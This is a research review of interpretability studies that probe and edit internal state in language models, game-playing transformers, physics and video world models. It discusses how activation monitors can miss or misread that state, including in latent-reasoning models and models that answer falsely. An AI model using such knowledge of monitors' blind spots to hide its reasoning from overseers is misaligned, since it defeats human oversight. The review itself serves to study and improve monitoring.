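*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early study of changing situations, reported that a linear readout could recover each entity's current properties from two older models, BART and T5. But later work traced most of that accuracy to trivial cases, as Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) point out in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) judged models by their predictions instead of a linear readout, and concluded that they either didn't capture the state of the world or didn't use it.

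Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used a stricter test. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes and then change them by putting in new objects, removing some, and moving others between boxes. Each text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. They studied Google's Gemma-2-2B and two Meta models, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. In the two Meta models, they trained three sets of linear probes on the activity at the final "the", with one probe in each set for each of 100 possible objects:

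- global probes: which box is the object in, if any?
- local probes: is the object in the box that the text asks about?
- mention probes: has the text mentioned the object at all?

Most of the 100 objects don't appear in any given text, and a probe can get those right by always predicting "nowhere". Tang and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 on this score, where chance was about 0.12, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. The mention probes also did well, so the model had a record of which objects were mentioned, but not one sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

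The local score makes the probes look better than they are, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes and a probe that always answered "no" would usually be right. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were there. Even so, probes did far worse earlier in the text, and the contents of Box 1 became readable only after the request for them. At the box number that ends each sentence describing a change, similar probes found 29% of the objects in that box, and only 13% of their reports were correct. At the box number in the final phrase, two words before the end, the figures were 36% and 9%.

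Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model works through the changes in order, layer by layer. If it did, probes for the box's earlier contents should do best in earlier layers, but they didn't. The model seems to gather all the information relevant to the box at once.

One weakness of this evidence is that CodeLlama-13B listed a box's full contents correctly in fewer than 30% of cases once the text had changed that box. Llama-3.1-70B got 91% right after one change when the prompt included two worked examples, but Tang and colleagues probed it without those examples. Models can do much better on ordinary stories. Drożdż and Heilbron asked people and models where an object had ended up after characters carried things from place to place. People's accuracy fell from 87% with one object in one place to 65% with three objects in three places, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed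 close to perfect. That study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether models that track objects well keep a running record.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave language models texts in which, for example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the contents of R and S are then swapped. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B always chose the right object for a box, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 99% of the time. If these models rewrote their record of the whole arrangement at the swap, copying activity from the end of the swap sentence into another run should change the answers for all three boxes. It changed the answer for only one. Copying activity from just before the answer had a stronger effect and worked for every box.

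Oh and Demberg conclude that the models leave the original links in place and redirect the search when asked a question. When asked about Box R, the model follows S's link instead of R's and retrieves the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it. A propositional probe on the opening sentences would therefore probably still report that the rabbit is in Box R. The redirection works somewhat differently in Gemma and Llama, so a reading method built for Gemma might not work on Llama.

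### A tag that removes an object everywhere

When an object is removed, a model that leaves the original sentences untouched must avoid naming something the text still mentions. Tang and colleagues found that a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" makes the jar a less likely answer, relative to other objects, for every box, though the effect is strongest for Box 2.

Probes could detect, from the model's activity at both the word "jar" and the box number, that the sentence had taken the jar out of Box 2. Erasing the signal at "jar" made the model name the jar again, but erasing the signal at the box number made no difference. The model carries a readable record of which box lost the object, but it relies on a cruder tag that marks the object as removed regardless of which box it was in. That tag is enough for the original test because no object is in two boxes at once.

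Tang and colleagues predicted that such a tag would fail on three kinds of text. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out.

| Text | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. | What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

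Erasing the tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures of the first two kinds, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. Erasing it helped less with the third kind, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The larger model almost never failed in this third way, so at least some of these errors become less common as models get larger.

A plant log could contain the second pattern. If one entry clears the alarm on the first tank, a model of this kind might also treat the second tank's alarm as cleared, and even a probe that read the model's state perfectly would reproduce the error.

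### Stored but not read

Tang and colleagues used global probes to look for the whole arrangement in a single vector. But a transformer stores a key and a value in each layer for every token it has read. The key helps determine whether later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they copy if they do. Information from earlier tokens reaches later ones only through this key-value cache, which may also contain information that the model never retrieves.

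Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, tested whether models store such a record separately from whether they can use it. They had an unmodified model read a text that listed the contents of some boxes and then described a swap of two of them. They then hid everything except the swap sentence, which names two boxes and no objects, and asked what was in one of the boxes. Three models answered at most 6% of the questions correctly. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that works only while the model processes the question and the answer, so it couldn't alter what the model had stored. With the add-on, the models answered 75% to 100% correctly.

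A second task, with lines of computer code, shows how the models normally use this stored activity. Suppose the code sets a = 14, b = 18 and c = 20, followed by the line a = b + 1. Wu and Shomali replaced the stored activity for that last line with activity from a run in which it read a = c + 1. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B then answered 21 in 64% of such cases, compared with under 1% without the replacement. When they also hid the line c = 20, it never answered 21. The model had used the stored activity to find the right line and had taken the number from the visible text.

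The store also contained the number itself. With all the assignments hidden, the trained add-on could produce the right answer about half the time, using activity at a single token, the b in a = b + 1, mainly in layers 12 to 15 of 32. That token holds the value of b. The model does the addition only when someone asks for a, so even this hidden record only helps the model work out the new state and doesn't contain it.

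Wu and Shomali acknowledge that the add-on may compute part of the answer instead of finding it, a common worry with powerful probes. The add-on also learned something fairly narrow. After training on numbers from 10 to 25, it got at most 17% right on numbers from 30 to 45. A version trained on three kinds of box operation answered "nothing" to every question about a fourth. Still, these models clearly store more about a change than their answers show.

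### Models that do update the state

Transformers can learn to compute a full, up-to-date state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles. The models combined neighbouring shuffles into pairs in one layer, rather than going through them one at a time, then into fours in the next layer and eights in the one after, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. A linear probe could read the complete arrangement from the later layers.

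The middle layers are harder for an overseer to use. After two rounds of combining, the activity represents what the last four shuffles did together, which doesn't reveal where any object is. Some models used a different method, first working out whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even. A linear probe could read this parity from those models' early layers, but in the other models only at the end or not at all. The order of the training examples was enough to determine which method a model learned, so a probe that works on one model may fail on another trained in nearly the same way.

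Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently because the box texts name every object and specify which objects each change affects. The model can always look back at the earlier text, so it has little need to keep a running record. In the shuffling task, the input contains only the changes in position.

The training objectives also differ. Li and colleagues required the correct arrangement after every shuffle, so training in effect tested their models on the whole state at every step. Training tested Shai and colleagues' transformers in a similar way, because each next token depended on the hidden processes. In ordinary text, the next word rarely depends on the contents of all seven boxes.

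### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that writes "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch" is keeping a running record in plain language. Latent reasoning models don't write one. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes two of them, Coconut and CODI, which feed an internal vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word.

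Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplies its current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 3, it starts at 6, then gets 5 (the remainder of 6 × 9 + 1 = 55), then 16 (5 × 3 + 1). The model had six vectors to reason in before it answered.

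In two-step problems like this one, probes could read the intermediate value (5) from all six vectors. Liang and Pan then gave the model a wrong second input and copied in activity from a correct run. This often repaired the answer when they copied into the first or second vector, but never when they copied into a later one. The value was therefore still readable in later vectors, where changing it had no effect. The last input reached the answer without passing through the reasoning vectors.

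In three-step problems, both intermediate values were readable, but in problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two were. Liang and Pan explain this by how much earlier values still affect the result. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50 (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so the model can discard most of the earlier information. If a prime number replaces 50, multiplication by anything but zero is reversible, and every earlier input continues to affect the result. With a prime, the model made more mistakes, and its intermediate values became hard or impossible to read.

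*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a more positive result, finding that averaged groups of reasoning vectors closely match the activations of a model that writes out its steps. It concludes that they are faithful, compressed versions of those steps. Both findings can be true if they apply to different tasks, but a close match doesn't show that the answer depends on the recovered steps.

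### The question becomes part of the reading

A monitor that scanned CodeLlama-13B's activity before the final phrase would find little about the contents of Box 1, and might wrongly conclude that the model lacked that information. An overseer can avoid this mistake by having the monitor copy the model's stored activity, add a phrase such as "The valve is now" to the copy, and read the activity at the end of the phrase, without affecting the original run.

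The result then depends on the question as well as the probe. Probes that read the activity two words too early failed on the boxes, and other wordings of the question may fail too. To track twenty variables, the monitor has to ask twenty questions and repeat them whenever the situation changes.

Asking a model a question may also start a computation it would not otherwise have done. The reading then shows what the model can work out, which may differ from what its next action is based on. Even at the moment of answering, a probe can detect information along a direction that has little effect on the answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a linear probe could read a count from the activity just before the answer, but large changes along the probe's direction almost never altered the answer. Replacing the entire last-layer state with the state from another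 prompt changed the answer every time.

Asking may also lose part of the advantage of propositional probes, which read the activity at the words of the text, before the model had begun to answer, and so avoided the effect of the instruction to answer falsely. A state that forms only after the question is much closer to the answer, and whatever makes the model answer falsely may already have distorted it. Feng and colleagues didn't test changing situations, and Tang and colleagues didn't test models that answer falsely, so it is unclear how well a monitor could read a changing state from a model that misreports it.

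All the models in these probing studies are well behind the frontier. The largest, Llama-3.1-70B, dates from 2024, and the newest, Gemma 3 12B, is much smaller. The leading companies don't publish the weights of their best models, so few outsiders could repeat the experiments on them.

Keeping some variables up to date may also be more useful for frontier systems, because many of them now act over long tasks instead of only answering questions about a text. An agent that adjusts a valve every minute needs the tank's current level each time, much as Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, needs the current board at every move. Tracking is much less useful for variables that seldom affect the agent's actions, such as the state of a backup pump that has never had to start.

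## Do models of games, physics and video recover the true state?

In a game or a simulated world, experimenters know the true state at every moment, so they can check a probe's readings against it. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network, an eight-layer transformer, learned to predict the next move from 20 million lists of random legal moves. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

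### The wrong labels for the right board

Linear probes that classified each square of the Othello board as black, white or empty got more than 20% wrong, little better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

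Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% for colours. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so finding its colour requires the "exclusive or" of ownership and turn, which no linear probe can compute. Adding the probe's "mine" direction to the model's activity was enough to change a disc's owner. The predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 0.12 for the 2022 method and 2.7 with no change to the activity.

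Both sets of labels describe the same board, but an overseer who had tried only black and white would have concluded that no linear readout existed. Even this model doesn't seem to rely on the board alone. From about the middle of a game, it often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could first read the whole board. Edits to its internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suspect it uses both the board and some shortcuts.

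### Readable boards that nothing depends on

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board linearly even from a one-layer Othello-GPT, although edits to such shallow models had little effect. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, studied this gap between reading and editing by keeping the network the same and changing the world it learned from. They simplified Othello's rules in three ways and built Rayworld, in which two discs drift across a plane and the network receives only a row of brightness values from up to 128 rays.

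They edited the true state, for example by flipping a disc, and tried to change the latent state to match. One method pushes the activity along a linear probe's directions. The other trains a small network, called an *inverse map*, to produce the latent state from the true one, and overwrites the activity at one layer with its output. In the table, an edit score of −1 means the model's prediction still fits the old state, and +1 means it fits the new one. A probe score of 1 is perfect.

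| World | Linear probe | Edit along the probe | Edit by inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Simpler placement, discs flip | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.87 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

In the fourth world, every game fills the same chequerboard, so each square only gets one colour. Probes read the board perfectly even from an untrained network, and the trained network does not need to represent colour separately from position. The third world is more worrying for overseers because its legal moves do depend on the discs' colours, yet edits along an almost perfect probe still failed. The inverse map worked there only when Brodjian and colleagues fitted it to a single point in the game.

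In Rayworld, the probe's output matched the disc's new position exactly after the edit, but the predicted picture hardly changed. The model seems to shift its recent pictures along and gradually refine a draft of the next one, without using the discs' coordinates. The inverse map worked because it produced a rough version of that draft.

Brodjian and colleagues' explanation for these results is that a model needs to keep only the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future, and that summary may be coarser than the true state. To make a fuller state necessary, they drew each Rayworld frame from a viewpoint that the model couldn't know in advance. With eight rays, the score for edits along the probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the step that draws the frame could reread the whole history.

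### How a model learns something new

Another way to find out what a model relies on is to teach it a new task from very few examples. Any learner has to guess beyond its examples, and its guesses reveal which inputs it treats as alike. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this into a test called the *inductive bias probe*:

1. Choose a candidate for the true state, such as the Othello board.
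2. Make many small data sets in which the answer depends only on that state, for example by giving each board a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model on each data set.
4. Compare the copies' answers on other inputs.

If the model relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers for sequences that lead to different boards. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model tended to treat boards that allow the same next moves as if they were the same board. Like the language models that read about boxes, it can look back at its input instead of keeping a full record of the state.

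Vafa and colleagues connect this with a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which describes the model's computation as many separate rules of thumb. One rule might cover a disc enclosed from the left on one square, and another rule the same event on a different square. A probe could read the board well on average and still be wrong wherever a rule was missing. But some of their own results suggest that the model does represent the board. When they trained models to report which colour had more discs, the one that had already learned Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that hadn't.

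In their main test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its R², the share of the variation that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999. The researchers took the masses, relative positions and relative velocities as the candidate state, because these determine what happens next in Newtonian mechanics. They then made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, with answers that were linear functions of the state, and compared the transformer's answers with those of a reference model that received the state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

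The researchers then trained the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as F ∝ m₁m₂/r², and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search recovered Newton's law all five times when it was run on a reference model's predictions.

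The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the reference model received the masses. The orbit of a light planet reveals almost nothing about its mass, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also takes more force to accelerate. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, and a rerun with pairs of similar masses gave nearly the same result. A formula search also returns some formula for any set of predictions, so the five odd formulas show that the model predicted forces badly, but not that it contains five laws of gravity.

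Language models that have read about Newton's law can also fail to recognize it. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the force at the other moments were poor. Today's models are much stronger and might recognize the law.

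### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had missed Newton's law and tested three changes, one of them to how coordinates were represented. The 2025 model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own vector, initially random, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this poorly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained vectors with an R² of only 0.86, which was too imprecise for calculating distances accurately. Using fewer bins or more data helped, and entering the coordinates as plain numbers avoided the problem.

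When the model used plain numbers, however, small errors built up as it predicted from its own predictions, until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to tolerate such errors. With the right amount of noise, these models predicted better than models with bins at every data size tested, but they still didn't represent force precisely.

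The change that brought out Newtonian structure was to let the model see only the last two positions instead of 100. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model that sees two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, so it has to compute something equivalent. A model that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Linear probes found the corresponding variables:

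| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's parameters | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

Liu and colleagues didn't intervene on these variables, so they showed only that probes can decode them. All the orbits were around a star of the same mass, so acceleration depended only on position. A model that knew the planet's position therefore always had enough information to determine the acceleration, and the number of visible positions changed only how precisely a simple probe could read it. Because the mass never varied, the study also doesn't show that the short-sighted model learned how mass affects gravity.

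Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. The ellipse-fitting model predicted familiar orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose it, even though force is harder to read in it. Astronomers would recognize the model's variables, but an overseer who looked only for force would get an imprecise reading and could wrongly conclude that the model had no orderly state.

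### Learned simulators and controllers

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two networks that learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND produces each frame by gradually removing noise from an image. The true state values came from the games' memory. The table gives the R² of the best layer in Breakout. A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

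| Variable | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paddle position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Nonlinear probes added little, so the best layers store these variables roughly linearly. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, though, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position failed completely (R² of −0.27) while a nonlinear one reached 0.91, so an overseer has to choose the layer carefully. A linear probe can read the paddle and score from the pixels, so the perfect results for them are weak evidence of what the networks learned. The ball is a better test, and both networks made its position much easier to read than it is from the pixels. In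 Pong, linear probes read it with an R² of at least 0.95, but in Breakout the ball's height, which matters a great deal for hitting it, remained hard to recover.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activity along the probes' directions in Breakout. Stronger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. Pushes along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of pushes along the ball's. Zhang concludes that the model uses these variables, but Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball or paddle moved to the right place in the predicted frame. A strong enough push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

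Single frames also leave out motion. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested how well probes could read positions and velocities from DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, three systems that learn to control simulated machines. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, balance a pole on a moving cart and reach a target with a jointed arm. As a share of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels, the probes' error was mostly 0% to 7% for positions and 3% to 22% for velocities. Velocities were much harder to read from models that saw only images.

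The experimenters also had each model predict its own latent state several steps ahead, then compared the prediction with the latent state it computed from the images that followed. For TD-MPC2, trained on images of the cart and pole, the predictions accounted for only 30% of the variation in the latent state ten steps ahead. When the experimenters supplied the true velocities, this rose to 81%, but the controller's reward changed little. The controller may rely on shortcuts that are good enough for its task, or other parts of the system may compensate for the poor predictions.

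An overseer could miss such failures. In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to a perfect simulator of the cart and pole, but only to its rule for predicting the next state. Probes still read the current state perfectly, but the reward fell. A probe can confirm that a model correctly represents a tank as full without showing whether the model can predict what opening the valve will do.

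### Large video models

V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 learn from videos by filling in hidden parts. Developers have used V-JEPA 2 to plan a robot's movements without training it for the specific task, according to *Probing the Latent World* (2026). *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined both models with simulated videos of a moving ball. Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the earliest layers. The direction of motion became readable about a third of the way through the network, at the same depth as the difference between possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing.

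The models spread the direction of motion across many dimensions of their activity. The experimenters found a dimension that a probe could use, removed it, trained another probe on what remained, and could repeat this roughly 40 to 50 times. Pushing the activity along one of these dimensions left the decoded motion more than 80° off target, while pushing along all of them brought it within half a degree. The parts of the activity that carried the direction of motion also barely overlapped with those that separated possible from impossible events. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the models don't use factored physical variables shared across tasks.

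A monitor may still be able to read the variable, because a variable can occupy fifty dimensions and be separate from other variables, and reading it may take only a few of those dimensions. An object that vanishes or changes shape is impossible whichever way it was moving, so it isn't surprising that judging such events uses different activity. But testing whether the model uses the variable requires changing all the copies at once, and Joseph and colleagues checked their edits only with probes, not by looking at the model's predictions.

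Video generators contain similar information. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three of them (WAN, LTX and CogVideoX) backwards from finished videos to recover their internal activity. Linear probes recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 or more. Probes also distinguished possible from impossible videos with up to 81% accuracy on average, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. This information was easiest to read in the middle and later layers. But in WAN and CogVideoX, adding noise to early layers damaged the physics most, so the most readable layer may be a poor place to intervene.

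Harder scenes may expose the limits of these representations. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that on IntPhys 2, a newer test of impossible events, the activity for possible and impossible videos overlaps completely at every layer of the models it examined. It bases this on three-dimensional projections of the activity, which could hide a difference in other dimensions.

### Which variables go missing

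The studies tested different conditions for readable state, and the table covers three of them. It leaves out presence, because a variable that can be decoded must be present, and familiarity, because the experimenters chose familiar variables in every case.

| System | Decodable | Separate | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | yes, with the right labels | indirectly, by editing single squares | yes |
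| Othello variants and Rayworld | yes | indirectly, by editing single parts | depends on the world |
| Orbit model of 2025 | coordinates only roughly; force not tested | not tested | little sign of it in new tasks |
| Orbit models of 2026 | force or ellipse, depending on the visible past | not tested | not tested |
| IRIS and DIAMOND | mostly | not tested | weak evidence, IRIS only |
| Three controllers | positions better than velocities | not tested | not tested |
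| Video encoders | yes | overlap between tasks only | edits checked only by probes |
| Video generators | yes | not tested | whole layers only |

Variables that appear directly in the data, such as the position of a paddle or a ball, are usually decodable. Quantities that explain many cases at once, such as force, can be missing or blurred even when predictions are nearly perfect. Othello-GPT does track who owns each disc, though the list of moves doesn't include this, because many legal moves depend on ownership and a simpler substitute would often fail. The ellipse-fitting model had such a substitute for force. A model may be unable to learn a quantity like friction from its data because, as *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) points out, different values can produce nearly identical observations.

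Pump wear in an industrial plant is a quantity of this kind. It affects flow, vibration and temperature, so an engineer would want to know about it directly. But a controller that can forecast each of these measurements from that measurement's recent values has little need for a single variable for wear. A probe might still learn to estimate wear from its effects on those forecasts, and be accurate for the kinds of pump in its labelled examples. On a pump of another design, where the same wear has different effects, the probe's estimate could be badly wrong while the controller's short-term forecasts remained accurate.

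## Can readable state be built in, and what can overseers do without it?

A controller with no single variable for pump wear might develop one if its designers reserved a place for it. Designers of several kinds of world model divide the latent state before training and assign each part a particular function.

### A vector for each object

An object-centric model divides the state at time t into N vectors called slots, with one object in each:

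s_t = {slot₁, …, slot_N}.

If the guard and the thief each have a slot that also records their location, a monitor doesn't have to work out which location belongs to whom. But *World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the computation needed to model interactions between every pair of N objects grows with N², and that the design assumes the world splits cleanly into separate things. Liquid in a network of pipes, for example, doesn't split this way.

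In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model plans better when each of its slots holds one object. In their main task, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The model predicts how the slots will change, and a planner searches for actions that bring them close to the goal's slots. Plans succeeded 84.7% of the time when each slot held one object, compared with 74.7% when the encoder spread objects across several slots. Planning success rose with better separation, but levelled off once the objects were fairly well separated.

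Slots gave less of an advantage over models without them. DINO-WM, which uses features from a pretrained image network and doesn't divide them into objects, stayed nearly as reliable when colours and other details of the scene changed. A model trained from scratch did much worse, so most of the robustness seems to come from the pretrained features. In the pushing task, every model failed when the objects changed shape.

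The slots also don't always match the objects a person would pick out. In a second task, the encoder put a robot arm and its shadow in the same slot. Each slot is 128 numbers, and the design doesn't separate an object's position from its colour within them. The weaker encoder could move an object to a different slot between frames, so a monitor would have to find the object again each time.

### Four blocks that training can recover

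A factored state-space model divides the state by how variables influence one another over time. IFactor, from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, has four blocks. It sorts variables by whether the agent's last action affects them directly and whether they affect present or future reward. For a car, the blocks might contain:

| | Affects reward | Doesn't affect reward |
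|---|---|---|
| Action affects it directly | A: the car's speed and position | C: the music in the car |
| Action doesn't | B: other cars, the weather | D: distant scenery |

The model predicts each block separately from the previous state:

p(A′, B′, C′, D′) = p(A′ | A, B, action) · p(B′ | A, B) · p(C′ | A, B, C, D, action) · p(D′ | A, B, C, D).

Extra training terms encourage blocks A and B to predict future reward and discourage blocks C and D from doing so. Similar terms separate the blocks by whether they reflect the agent's actions.

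Under the accompanying theorem, these blocks are *block-wise identifiable*, meaning that each learned block matches the true one up to a one-to-one mapping. The theorem assumes that the world has this four-block structure and that variables influence one another only from one time step to the next. The current observation and the total future reward must together determine all the hidden variables and any noise in the reward. How the hidden variables shape the observations must also vary enough from state to state, which rules out purely linear sensors.

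A one-to-one mapping can still scramble the variables inside a block. Suppose block B contains a tank's level a and a pump's wear b. A model that stores a + b² and b has recovered the block, because subtracting the square of the second number from the first gives a. But a linear probe can't read a from those two numbers. An overseer can conclude from the theorem that the tank's level is separate from the other three blocks, but not that it is separate from the pump's wear.

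The assumption about observations also fails in the diamond vault case. If a thief feeds the camera a flawless image, the footage is the same whether the diamond is there or gone. If the reward depends only on the footage, the data don't distinguish the two situations.

On artificial data that met the assumptions, a nonlinear readout predicted each true block from its learned counterpart, and the reverse, with an R² of at least 0.97. Between blocks of different types, R² never exceeded 0.25. IFactor also matched or outperformed earlier models at controlling simulated robots in front of distracting backgrounds. In one of these tasks, a controller given only blocks A and B did better than controllers given more or less of the state.

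Variables can end up in unexpected blocks. In a pole-balancing task, the cart's position ended up in A but the pole's angle ended up in B, among the variables that actions don't affect, because a push moves the cart at once but reaches the pole one step later. In another task, a robot had to turn a screen green by pressing a button. The screen's colour ended up in C because the position of the arm on the button already predicted the reward. An overseer who ignored the "irrelevant" blocks would have missed whether the screen turned green, which was the goal of the task.

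### Numbers tied to physical quantities

Designers can also train particular latent numbers to match quantities that physicists already use. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, define the goal with an equation. Let z be the latent state, dyn the model's rule for predicting the next one, v a map from latent states to physical variables, and dyn_phys the true laws of motion. Then a physically interpretable model satisfies

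v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)).

Under this definition of a world model, reading the variables and then applying the laws of physics must give the same result as letting the model predict and then reading the variables. This requirement excludes a model whose present state is readable but whose predictions are wrong. Li and colleagues' definition covered only states, so it would allow such a model.

Peper and colleagues tested the idea on pole balancing, which has four physical variables, and on landing a spacecraft, which has eight. Their models had 64 latent numbers, and only the first few had physical labels. A separate encoder for the physical variables made long-range predictions of them more accurate. Using velocities estimated from successive positions as labels also improved these predictions, which shows that known physics can supply some unmeasured labels.

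To make the models easier to verify, they also replaced the network that draws each predicted image with three smaller ones, each responsible for part of the picture:

| | One network | Three smaller networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pole: number of weights | 200,259 | 144,665 |
| Pole: average image error | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| Lander: number of weights | 360,773 | 78,101 |
| Lander: average image error | 0.188 | 0.306 |

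The smaller networks received only the true physical variables, while the single network received a learned latent state. The smaller networks' higher error may therefore come from their size or from lacking the information that those variables leave out.

### World models written in symbols

A program or a causal graph gives every variable a name. If each of a plant's 20 binary variables depends on at most three variables from the moment before, a causal graph of the plant needs at most 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities for each action, compared with about a trillion for the full table of transitions. This advantage shrinks quickly as the connections multiply, since a single variable that depends on all 20 needs over a million probabilities. Peper and colleagues mention a system that learns symbolic rules and revises them when its environment changes, and another that turns dashcam footage into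 a script for a driving simulator. People can check such a script line by line, but a script for the plant wouldn't show a leak that its rules leave out.

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) wants to produce a model of this kind that covers far more of the world. It would have no goals and no agent attached, and people would study it for knowledge that could make advanced AI safe. Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

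People can keep only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand cells and economies by chunking, which means breaking a thing into parts, understanding each part, and then treating the whole as a unit. From this, Ruthenis infers that the world itself can be described in steps that are each simple given the earlier ones, so a capable mind can always model it in chunks.

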